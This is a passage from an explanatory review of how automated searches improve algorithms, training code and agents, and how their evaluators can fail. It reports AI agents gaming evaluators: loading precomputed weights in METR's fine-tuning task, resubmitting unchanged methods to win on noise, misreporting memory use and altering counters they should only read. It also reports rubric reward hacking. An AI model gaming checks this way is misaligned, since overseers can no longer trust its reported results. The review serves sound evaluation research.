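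3. AIChilles records how often each line of the evolved program runs, and favours workloads that produce a new pattern. This stops the search from finding the same crash again and again.
4. It groups the cases by the function that dominated the run, and counts each group as one weakness.

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 programs, which came from five systems problems, three evolutionary frameworks and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). In each case they took the program that scored highest with the original evaluator. They found 49 distinct weaknesses:

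| Kind of regression | What counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The evolved program crashes or returns an invalid result where the original succeeds | 7 |
| Running time | It takes longer than the original by at least a chosen factor | 25 |
| Memory | Its peak memory use exceeds the original's by at least a chosen factor | 11 |
| Solution quality | Its solution scores lower than the original's | 6 |

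All six programs for Prism had at least one weakness. A program that GPT-5 and the framework AdaEvolve produced for expert balancing had none, but the transaction scheduler they produced had nine. The 36 time and memory regressions depend on the factors the user chooses, and some may be harmless. A scheduler that takes ten times as long is a problem if it runs before every transaction but not if it runs once a night.

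One of the crashes occurred in the expert-balancing problem described above. The original program gives extra replicas one at a time to the expert with the highest load per replica, and recalculates the loads after each one. To save time, a program evolved with AdaEvolve and Claude hands them out in batches of 20. It calculates the loads once per batch, lists the 20 busiest experts, and gives each a replica. On a workload with 8 experts and 288 physical replicas, the list can contain only 8 entries, so the program crashes when its loop tries to read a ninth.

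The list is long enough when there are 20 or more experts, so an evaluator that used only such workloads could never reveal the fault. An average of 36 replicas per expert is unusual, and many operators would never use it, but the original program handles it.

Batching also makes the balance worse on some workloads that don't cause a crash. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one replica each and two more to hand out. The original gives both to the first expert, so the highest load per replica falls to 30. A batch of two gives one each to the first and second experts, and the highest load is 45. Zhou and colleagues found that the loss grew with the number of experts and layers.

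In transaction scheduling, the original algorithm tries a small, fixed number of options at each step. The version from GPT-5 and AdaEvolve runs several kinds of search one after another and stores every partial schedule it has examined. This works on the small workloads in the evaluator, but its running time and memory use grow quickly on larger ones. It could delay transactions by more time than its better ordering saves.

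Ordinary testing tools found fewer of these problems than AIChilles did. Zhou and colleagues ran AIChilles, two kinds of fuzzing, the Hypothesis library and a single AI agent for six hours each, with the same workload settings. None of the alternatives found a quality regression, which often appears only under a particular combination of settings. On Prism, AIChilles used about $9 of language-model calls and 2.4 hours of processor time, so a team could afford to run it on every program it considers for release.

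### Putting the weakness search inside the loop

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They first warned the model about all four kinds of regression in the prompt, but the resulting programs still had at least one kind on each of the five problems. In a second experiment, they used AIChilles to search every candidate for weaknesses for 100 iterations. If it found one, they penalised the candidate and showed the model the workload responsible. The table shows the scores of the selected programs on the original evaluator.

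| Problem | Original program | AdaEvolve | AdaEvolve with warning | AdaEvolve with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Model placement (Prism) | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Expert balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Table reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Data transfer between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

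With AIChilles in the loop, the gain fell from 49% to 3.9% on transaction scheduling and from 19% to zero on model placement. The score on expert balancing rose. The feedback may have steered the search away from the batching shortcut, but a single higher score could also be luck, because Oved and colleagues found that such searches vary a lot from run to run.

The gains were probably lost for more than one reason. The fast-growing search in the transaction scheduler suggests that its high score depended on extra computing, which AIChilles penalised. The rule is also very strict, because a single bad workload is enough to penalise a candidate. A program that does better on 99% of workloads and slightly worse on the rest would count as weak, although many teams would be glad to use it.

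AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but it had already been used to select them, so it could not serve as an independent test. A weakness with a 1% chance of turning up in each of 100 independent tries would be missed 37% of the time, and a loop with hundreds of candidates would tend to keep those whose weaknesses are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues' own results suggest that automated search misses some weaknesses. They explain, from reading the code, how Engram's program for Prism can settle on poor placements, but the automated search found no quality regressions in any Engram program. A fairer final check would use another tool or recorded workloads that the loop had never used.

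### Limiting what a candidate controls

Dwivedula and colleagues tried to rule out some faults in advance. They first let Claude Opus 4.5 write cache eviction rules freely for libCacheSim, a cache simulator. Several candidates, including the best one, declared 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per object but used up to 40. The simulator used the declared figure to decide whether another object would fit. For example, a million-byte cache has room for about 7,100 objects of 100 bytes with 40 bytes of overhead each, but the simulator would have admitted about 8,600. Holding more objects raised the hit rate without any improvement in the rule.

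A coding agent with access to the whole codebase did no better at following the simulator's rules. In four of ten runs, it changed internal counters that it was only supposed to read. Another program could release the same memory twice, a serious bug that never appeared in testing.

At the other extreme, Dwivedula and colleagues let the model choose only among eight objects that a standard rule had already picked for possible eviction. This removed the violations but also nearly all the benefit. When the standard rule was to evict the least recently used object, the best program did about as well as the rule alone.

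Their framework, Vulcan, gives the candidate an intermediate amount of control. The candidate is a function that either scores each option, such as by how useful a cached object is, or computes a single value, such as how many servers to run. It can request statistics like moving averages, but trusted library code stores the data and calculates them. The candidate therefore doesn't report its own memory use and can't misreport it, though the team still has to count the library's memory use. The candidate must be written in a small language without pointers, memory allocation or unlimited loops, so it can't corrupt memory, leak it or run forever, provided the library code is sound. Setting this up took 62 to 104 lines of code per problem.

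The restrictions did little harm to performance. For spot instances in one region, Vulcan's rule saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule, while a rule from unrestricted search saved $4.31. With several regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than unrestricted search. Dwivedula and colleagues also report that Vulcan's single-region rule saved 4.9 times as much as Uniform Progress. This ratio counts only savings beyond those of the greedy rule, so it is not directly comparable with the 7% gain in Cheng and colleagues' study. By the same measure, the unrestricted rule saved about three times as much as Uniform Progress.

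Safe code can still be slow or mediocre. Vulcan's rules beat all nine established algorithms in only two of 32 cache settings, and on average they took 13 times as long to run as the simplest rule.

### Two readings of the evidence

| Evidence | Optimistic reading | Cautious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' case studies | A few hours and at most $20 of computing can match or beat expert designs | The scores come from simulators and a limited set of workloads |
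| Google's scheduler | A gain in a simulator can hold up across a whole company's machines | The candidate was one short formula with little power to do damage |
| The 49 weaknesses | An automated search can find many faults before release | The highest-scoring programs often have costs that the evaluator ignores |
| AIChilles inside the loop | Expert balancing improved, and two other problems kept part of their gains | The two largest gains almost disappeared |
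| Vulcan | Narrow limits on a candidate can leave most of the gain intact | Without them, even the best candidate broke the simulator's rules |

The cautious reading is more convincing for long programs chosen only by their score, and the optimistic reading for short rules that control little and pass a test on new workloads. Of these results, only Google's scheduler has measurements from a production system, and one case is weak evidence of how others would perform there.

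The 49 weaknesses also lack a comparison with human-written algorithms. Uniform Progress, a human-designed algorithm from an award-winning paper, cost more than the simple greedy rule in 52% of Dwivedula and colleagues' test cases, which is also a quality regression by AIChilles' definition. Running the same search on human-written improvements would show how much of the problem is specific to AI.

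## Scoring changes to AI models, training code and agents

A search can also improve AI systems, but how far a team can trust the evaluator depends on what the candidates change. Training code that must produce the same model in less time is the easiest to check. A training recipe, meaning the data, the objective and the settings, is harder because the evaluator has to determine whether the new model is better. Agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, need a separate check for every task. Open-ended research is the hardest because nobody can specify in advance what counts as a good result.

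### Training code that must give the same model

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. The faster code must still pass correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, a commentary on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

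Anthropic reported these figures about its own models, and they depend on how slow the original code was. Engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from the code that trains large commercial models, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. If the code and the checks stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than either number. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it is closer to optimising a GPU kernel, although *The Research Loop* regards it as original research.

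METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has a similar task in RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering problems. The agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further). The evaluator times the script and compares the final weights with those from the original script. An agent can achieve a fast time and matching weights without training anything, by obtaining the finished weights beforehand and having the script load them. METR reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it had tried its tasks on people and agents to make them robust to cheating, but still counted reward hacking in all 21 runs of the fine-tuning task.

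Two more tasks accounted for the other 18 of the 39 hacks that METR counted in 128 RE-Bench runs. The 55 runs on the remaining tasks had none, so the overall rate of 30% depends heavily on which tasks are included.

The fine-tuning evaluator measured the time and the weights, but did not confirm that the timed run had produced the weights. A sound check has to tie the code, the data, the time and the final weights to one another:

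1. Copy only the candidate's code to a clean machine that holds no finished weights or other files from the search.
2. Choose training data that the candidate has not seen, and train a reference model on it with the original code.
3. Run the candidate on the same data, with a timer it cannot change, until the final weights are complete.
4. Compare those weights with the reference.

Stored weights now fail because they come from different data. The evaluator should also reject the model as it was before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change the weights only slightly, so a loose tolerance could accept a script that does nothing. Comparing weights works best for short training runs, because small rounding differences can grow over long ones. For longer runs, comparing the models' errors on held-out data makes more sense.

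### Training recipes and lucky runs

An engineer usually changes a training recipe to get a better model, so the evaluator has no reference weights to compare with. It has to train a model with each candidate recipe and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) searched for training recipes this way to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

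For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

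The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents had to improve every benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. The same recipe with another seed gives a slightly different model and a different score. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and a team trains each of two recipes *n* times, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of

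$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With σ = 1 point and three seeds per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is 0.8 points, so a real gain of half a point would not stand out from the noise. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point takes 32 runs of each recipe, or 64 in total. These take 32 GPU-hours if each run takes 30 minutes on one GPU, but 64 weeks if each run takes a week and they run one after another.

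Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, although it never became a reported result. Even without cheating, the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their best of about 150 scores. Researchers should therefore retrain the finalists with new seeds.

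### Reusing the same test questions

Scores alone can reveal a benchmark's answers, so Chen and colleagues overstate when they write that an agent that submits a trained model and never sees the test questions "cannot overfit a benchmark". Suppose a benchmark has 200 true-or-false questions, and a program submits 200 sets of random answers. The program reverses every answer in any set that scores below 50%, which leaves the sets right about 53% of the time. It then takes the majority answer to each question across the 200 sets. This gets about 79% of the benchmark's questions right, but the program would still get only 50% on new questions.

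An agent that submits 150 training methods gets far less information from the scores, because it can't choose the model's answers one by one. But each time it keeps a change because the score rose, it fits the method a little more closely to those questions. The held-out benchmark protects against this as long as the team doesn't also reuse it to select methods. For some later tests, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so only the tests after that choice were independent.

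A method can also overfit to a benchmark's style, which fresh questions in the same style would probably not reveal. Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and the model got worse on a third. They repeated the test with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The agents improved results on whichever benchmark was used to score them, but the winning methods' average change on other benchmarks was close to zero.

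Two of the jailbreak benchmarks also rewarded indiscriminate refusal. On one of them, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a separate check for over-refusal closed only 29%. With the most extreme methods, the model complied with just 6% of harmless requests.

Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores brought little extra benefit. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool, to test methods from different parts of two leaderboards. In Petri, one language model generates situations meant to provoke the behaviour, and a model judge grades the responses, giving lower grades to safer ones.

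| Position on the leaderboard | Hidden instructions | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| A tenth of the way up | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| About the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Near the top (the winner) | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The benchmarks may not measure any remaining improvement, or the small models may not be able to get much safer. Luck may also explain some of the winners' lead. Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as an open question because there were only four methods per behaviour.

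### Losses that a weak check allows

The searches also had to preserve the models' general abilities. The evaluator rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals are wide enough that a drop of about 11 to 13 points could pass.

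Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell. A better rule would set the largest loss the team will accept, such as 2 points, and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. For a model that scores around 70%, that evidence could take about 4,000 questions, or fewer if the evaluator compares the two models question by question.

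### Gains that shrink in larger models

Searches usually test training recipes on small models because large ones take too long to train. But the recipe that does best in a small test may do worse at full scale. Suppose the part of the model's error that training can remove is *C*<sup>−0.10</sup> with the old recipe and 0.95 × *C*<sup>−0.09</sup> with the new one, where *C* is the amount of computing relative to the small test. The new recipe is then 5% better in the small test, equal to the old one at about 170 times the computing, and 4% worse at 10,000 times. Testing the finalists at three or four sizes would show whether the advantage is shrinking.

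Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. This is useful evidence over a narrow range. In the example above, the new recipe would still be 3.5% better with 4.7 times as much computing.

They also ran a search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 5 choosing the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. Searching on the large model avoids the problem of scale, but the search used the same audit to score its attempts, so 65% is not a held-out result.

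### Building the evaluator before improving an agent

Changing an agent's prompts takes far less computing than retraining a model, but checking the agent's work can take more preparation. An agent that reorganises a folder may leave out a directory or alter a document, and may not report the mistake in its closing message. MCPMark, a benchmark of such tasks, uses handwritten verifiers, and experts needed several hours to build each task and its verifier.

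Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, had language models write the evaluators before any optimisation began:

1. A model reads the task and the starting files, then describes final states that are correct, clearly wrong or almost correct. Ordinary code creates these states.
2. The model writes a program to tell the correct states from the wrong ones. Once the program is accurate enough, the system freezes it.
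3. A search varies the agent's prompts and keeps the variants that the frozen evaluator scores best.
4. If a wrong result passes, the system compares it with a stronger model's result, creates new test states from the differences and revises the evaluator. The revised version must give the same verdicts on all earlier test states.

Li, Yuksel and colleagues measured the evaluators' accuracy against MCPMark's own verifiers, which the models never saw. On 30 file-handling tasks, the evaluators and verifiers agreed on all 141 constructed states, but Claude had written both the states and the evaluators, so the same oversight could affect both. On 122 states that agents produced later, the evaluators agreed with the verifiers on 113, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six.

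The evaluators accepted only 4% of the wrong states, but those three false accepts made up 14% of the final results they accepted from GLM-5.2, the weaker of the two models tested. In one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty directories. The evaluator checked only five of them, and GLM-5.2 left out the other three. A three-line revision fixed the evaluator, and GLM-5.2 then solved the task. The system also repaired the other two faulty evaluators, but GLM-5.2 still failed those tasks.

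The search raised the number of tasks GLM-5.2 solved from 6 to 18 out of 30, according to MCPMark's verifiers. Claude improved from 27 to 30, which could be chance. Li, Yuksel and colleagues ran each search once and didn't compare it with the same number of plain retries, so some of GLM-5.2's gain may come from having more attempts.

Database tasks were harder. Of 21 tasks, three had success conditions that the evaluator couldn't observe properly, and three more had evaluators that didn't agree well enough with MCPMark's. On 12 of the remaining 15, neither model found a solution within the limits of the search.

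Li, Yuksel and colleagues warn that these results don't show that generated evaluators are reliable without an independent verifier. The experiments relied on MCPMark's verifiers to select evaluators that were good enough to use, identify the three false accepts, and confirm the stronger model's results before the system used them for comparison. One possible substitute is to flag every accepted result from the weaker model that differs from the stronger model's. In the file-handling experiment, this would have caught all three false accepts but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results, leaving a person with 13 results to inspect instead of 21.

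### Research without a fixed score

In open-ended research, choosing what to measure is part of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data when the correct answers are not yet available. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and GPUs for experiments.

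The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the first project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the second, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then concluded that no such detector could gain anything from the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot establish this.

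Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that a fault in the original software caused them. But the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

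### Does checkability explain the difference?

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so a stronger model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The tasks differed in several ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce a known behaviour in a given model | Answer a question by any suitable method |
| Feedback | Benchmark scores after each training run | The agent's own experiments and AI reviews of drafts |
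| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per behaviour | One paper per run |
| Standard of success | Better than the original model, including on held-out tests | Acceptable to experts at a leading conference |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. When one of Chen and colleagues' agents had a bad idea, it got a low score and could try something else. In the other study, an agent had to decide whether an idea had failed because it was wrong or because the experiment was too small. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

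The agents also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit in both papers, despite having instructions about length. A few lines of code could have enforced the limit, so an agent may miss even an easily checked requirement if the loop doesn't test for it.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with people is also evidence for the value of repeated scoring, at least as much as for the agents' research ability. They asked 28 experienced researchers to propose training methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. But the researchers could not see scores and revise their ideas.

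The difference in standards weakens the case that checkability is the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly adapted published methods. For example, 98% of the proposals on the tendency to agree with users used versions of one approach. A conference reviewer might reject such work as unoriginal even if the method performs well.

A more direct test, which neither study tried, would give the agents a score to optimise for one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions. For the detector, researchers could collect real cases in which new data did or did not reduce a model's accuracy, and measure how well each candidate detector tells them apart. On a measure of this kind, where 0.5 is chance, the agent's detector scored 0.76 with artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 with real ones. If agents did much better when they could optimise against a benchmark of real cases, that would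 support the explanation. Building the benchmark would itself take research judgement, because someone has to decide which changes count as harmful and which cases are representative.

### How far this could automate AI research

AI agents can already do much of the search for better methods when people have built sound benchmarks and each trial is short. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories consists of improving well-defined measures, so they concede that faster AI progress may not require agents to do open-ended research.

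People still have to prepare those measures. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. They also expect progress to slow when an unwanted behaviour appears only when an agent works for days, because a search could then include far fewer trials.

Without a reliable measure, automated research can also produce false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in making AI systems safe are hard to supervise, so agents may produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study did notice the errors, but they had spent months on the same questions, and the two papers were plainly weak. The study therefore can't show how often experts would miss an error in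 a convincing paper.

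## Scoring qualities that tests do not capture

Open-ended research is an extreme case, but ordinary software work also has goals that tests don't measure. A team may want a change to fit the rest of its code, be easy to maintain, resist attacks and make sense to users. A change can pass every test without meeting any of these goals.

### Why some goals resist an automatic check

Sometimes nobody has stated the goal. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, wrote its tasks and grading criteria. One task asks for a C++ function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The result looks the same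 today, so a test of the output passes. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainers wanted the whole message to go through the function, but the task description did not mention long warnings. Such gaps are common in tasks taken from real projects because, according to OpenAI, developers often settle the details in long exchanges, so the description, the final code and the tests don't always match.

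Other effects appear too late for the evaluator to measure. Nobody knows how much work a change will take to maintain until someone has to modify the code again. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 changes written by AI agents and accepted by projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects, so if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others when the projects accepted them.

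Security is hard to test because an attacker chooses the input. Random tests will almost never reveal a fault that affects one input in a trillion, but an attacker who reads the code can work out which input triggers it. An evaluator can check for known weaknesses. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge decided whether the findings of auditing tools matched known vulnerabilities, and it agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. The judge could compare the findings with evidence of the vulnerability. New code has no such evidence, and a clean audit may only mean that the auditor missed something.

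Code can check that documentation describes every function and that its examples run, but only a newcomer can show whether it teaches anyone to use the program. A trial with users would measure this, but it takes too long to repeat for thousands of candidate versions.

Finally, experts may disagree on what a good solution is, so the task fails Wei's first condition, which requires that everyone agree. METR measured how often this happens by asking maintainers to judge AI-written code.

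### METR's studies of patches that pass the tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares test results with a review of the whole patch. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task where possible, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

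Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The sample is too small to tell how often a passing patch is ready to merge. If half of all passing patches were ready, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four was. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers.

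The second study, from March 2026, is much stronger. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

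METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% to adjust for disagreement among reviewers. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the adjusted rate was 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 patches, the true human rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also had no automated checks to run, and the models got one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. It also found that test scores were rising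 faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only the models that led the field at their release.

### Static measures

A static measure is a number calculated from the program's text without running it. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, use two of them to follow what happens when agents extend their own programs again and again. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions:

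$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,C(f)>10} C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}{\sum_{f} C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}$$

Here *L*(*f*) is the number of lines in function *f*, and *C*(*f*) is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in it, such as `if` statements, plus one. The agents' programs were on average 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as 473 open-source projects, and erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Telling the agents to write clean code improved the starting point but did not slow the decline.

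Orlanski and colleagues hid these scores from the agents, so they did not test what happens when a search optimises the scores. The erosion score would be easy to exploit. A module with one function of 100 lines and a complexity of 19, and ten functions of nine lines and a complexity of 2, has an erosion of 190/250, or 76%. A programmer could split the long function in half and have the first half end by calling the second. If each half has nine decisions, each has a complexity of 10, just inside the limit, and erosion falls to zero. The code is no simpler, and a reader has to follow variables from one half to the other.

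Simple measures are also poor predictors of which changes maintainers accept. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 40 pairs of performance fixes, each with one accepted and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The accepted fix was smaller in 23 pairs, close to the 20 expected by chance.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. In FrontierCode, a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, it earns the weights of the criteria it meets. Tests and commands check behaviour and formatting, simple rules limit which files and how many lines a patch may change, and a model assesses qualities such as readability. A maintainer spent more than 40 hours on each task.

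Part of that time was spent testing the rubric. For each task, the writer tried to get a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then wrote an unusual but valid one to see whether the rubric would reject it. The writer also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores distinguished them. Cognition's own figure is 81% fewer false accepts than on SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the announcement the company describes the same 81% as a reduction in all errors.

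A rubric can fail under optimisation even when the judge applies it well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Three leading models then compared its medical answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

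The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A longer answer could therefore gain a lot and lose very little. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights, so they have shown only a correlation. A code rubric that rewards comments, error handling and extra tests would probably have the same weakness unless it also penalised unnecessary code.

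### Model judges

A model judge can assess qualities that are hard to express in code, and on ordinary material it often agrees with people. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model judge decided whether programs broke the explicit requirements of a task, and it matched the human reviewers' majority verdict 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

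That may not be accurate enough for a search. Suppose the judge is wrong 15% of the time on both good and bad candidates, and 10% of candidates are good. By the precision formula given earlier, only about 39% of the candidates it accepts are good.

A stricter judge can avoid accepting bad work, but it also rejects more good work. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge assessed 292 merges, each combining two conflicting edits to a program. It accepted none of the merges that people had rejected, but only 64.6% of those that people had accepted. On new merges, however, it accepted four of the five that failed a simple check of the code's structure. An evaluator should therefore run such checks first and use the judge only on merges that pass.

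*Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that when models judge code, their verdicts depend on the choice of model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt, and that smaller models often accept incorrect code.

Agreement measured before a search can be a poor predictor of errors during it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept but all three reference models rejected.

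| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the reference models before training | Newly accepted criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Splitting a criterion such as "handles empty and duplicate items" into two might prevent the first kind.

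Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. To reduce this divergence, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion being scored every time. In science, when about half were left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were used. But the score in the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping that run at its peak would have helped more. Finding the peak required the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

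In both studies, models provided the measure of true quality, and the trained models wrote answers rather than programs. The size of the effect may therefore differ for code, but the mechanism should be much the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging several scores from the judge reduces the noise but not the bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that declare their own success. A search can therefore raise its score by finding answers that the bias favours.

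### Learning from pairs

People who can't write down a rule for good code can often say which of two versions they prefer. Preference learning, the method behind the reward models described earlier, usually gives each version *A* a score *s<sub>A</sub>* and fits the scores so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A score learned this way can pick up qualities that nobody has named. In *Merged, Not Measured*, a model judge given both fixes predicted the accepted one better than any single measured feature did. It detected, for instance, when a fix added unnecessary complexity.

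Optimising the learned score first raises true quality, then lowers it as the search moves away from the examples people compared, a pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combining several reward models as a common remedy. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same human comparisons may make some of the same mistakes.

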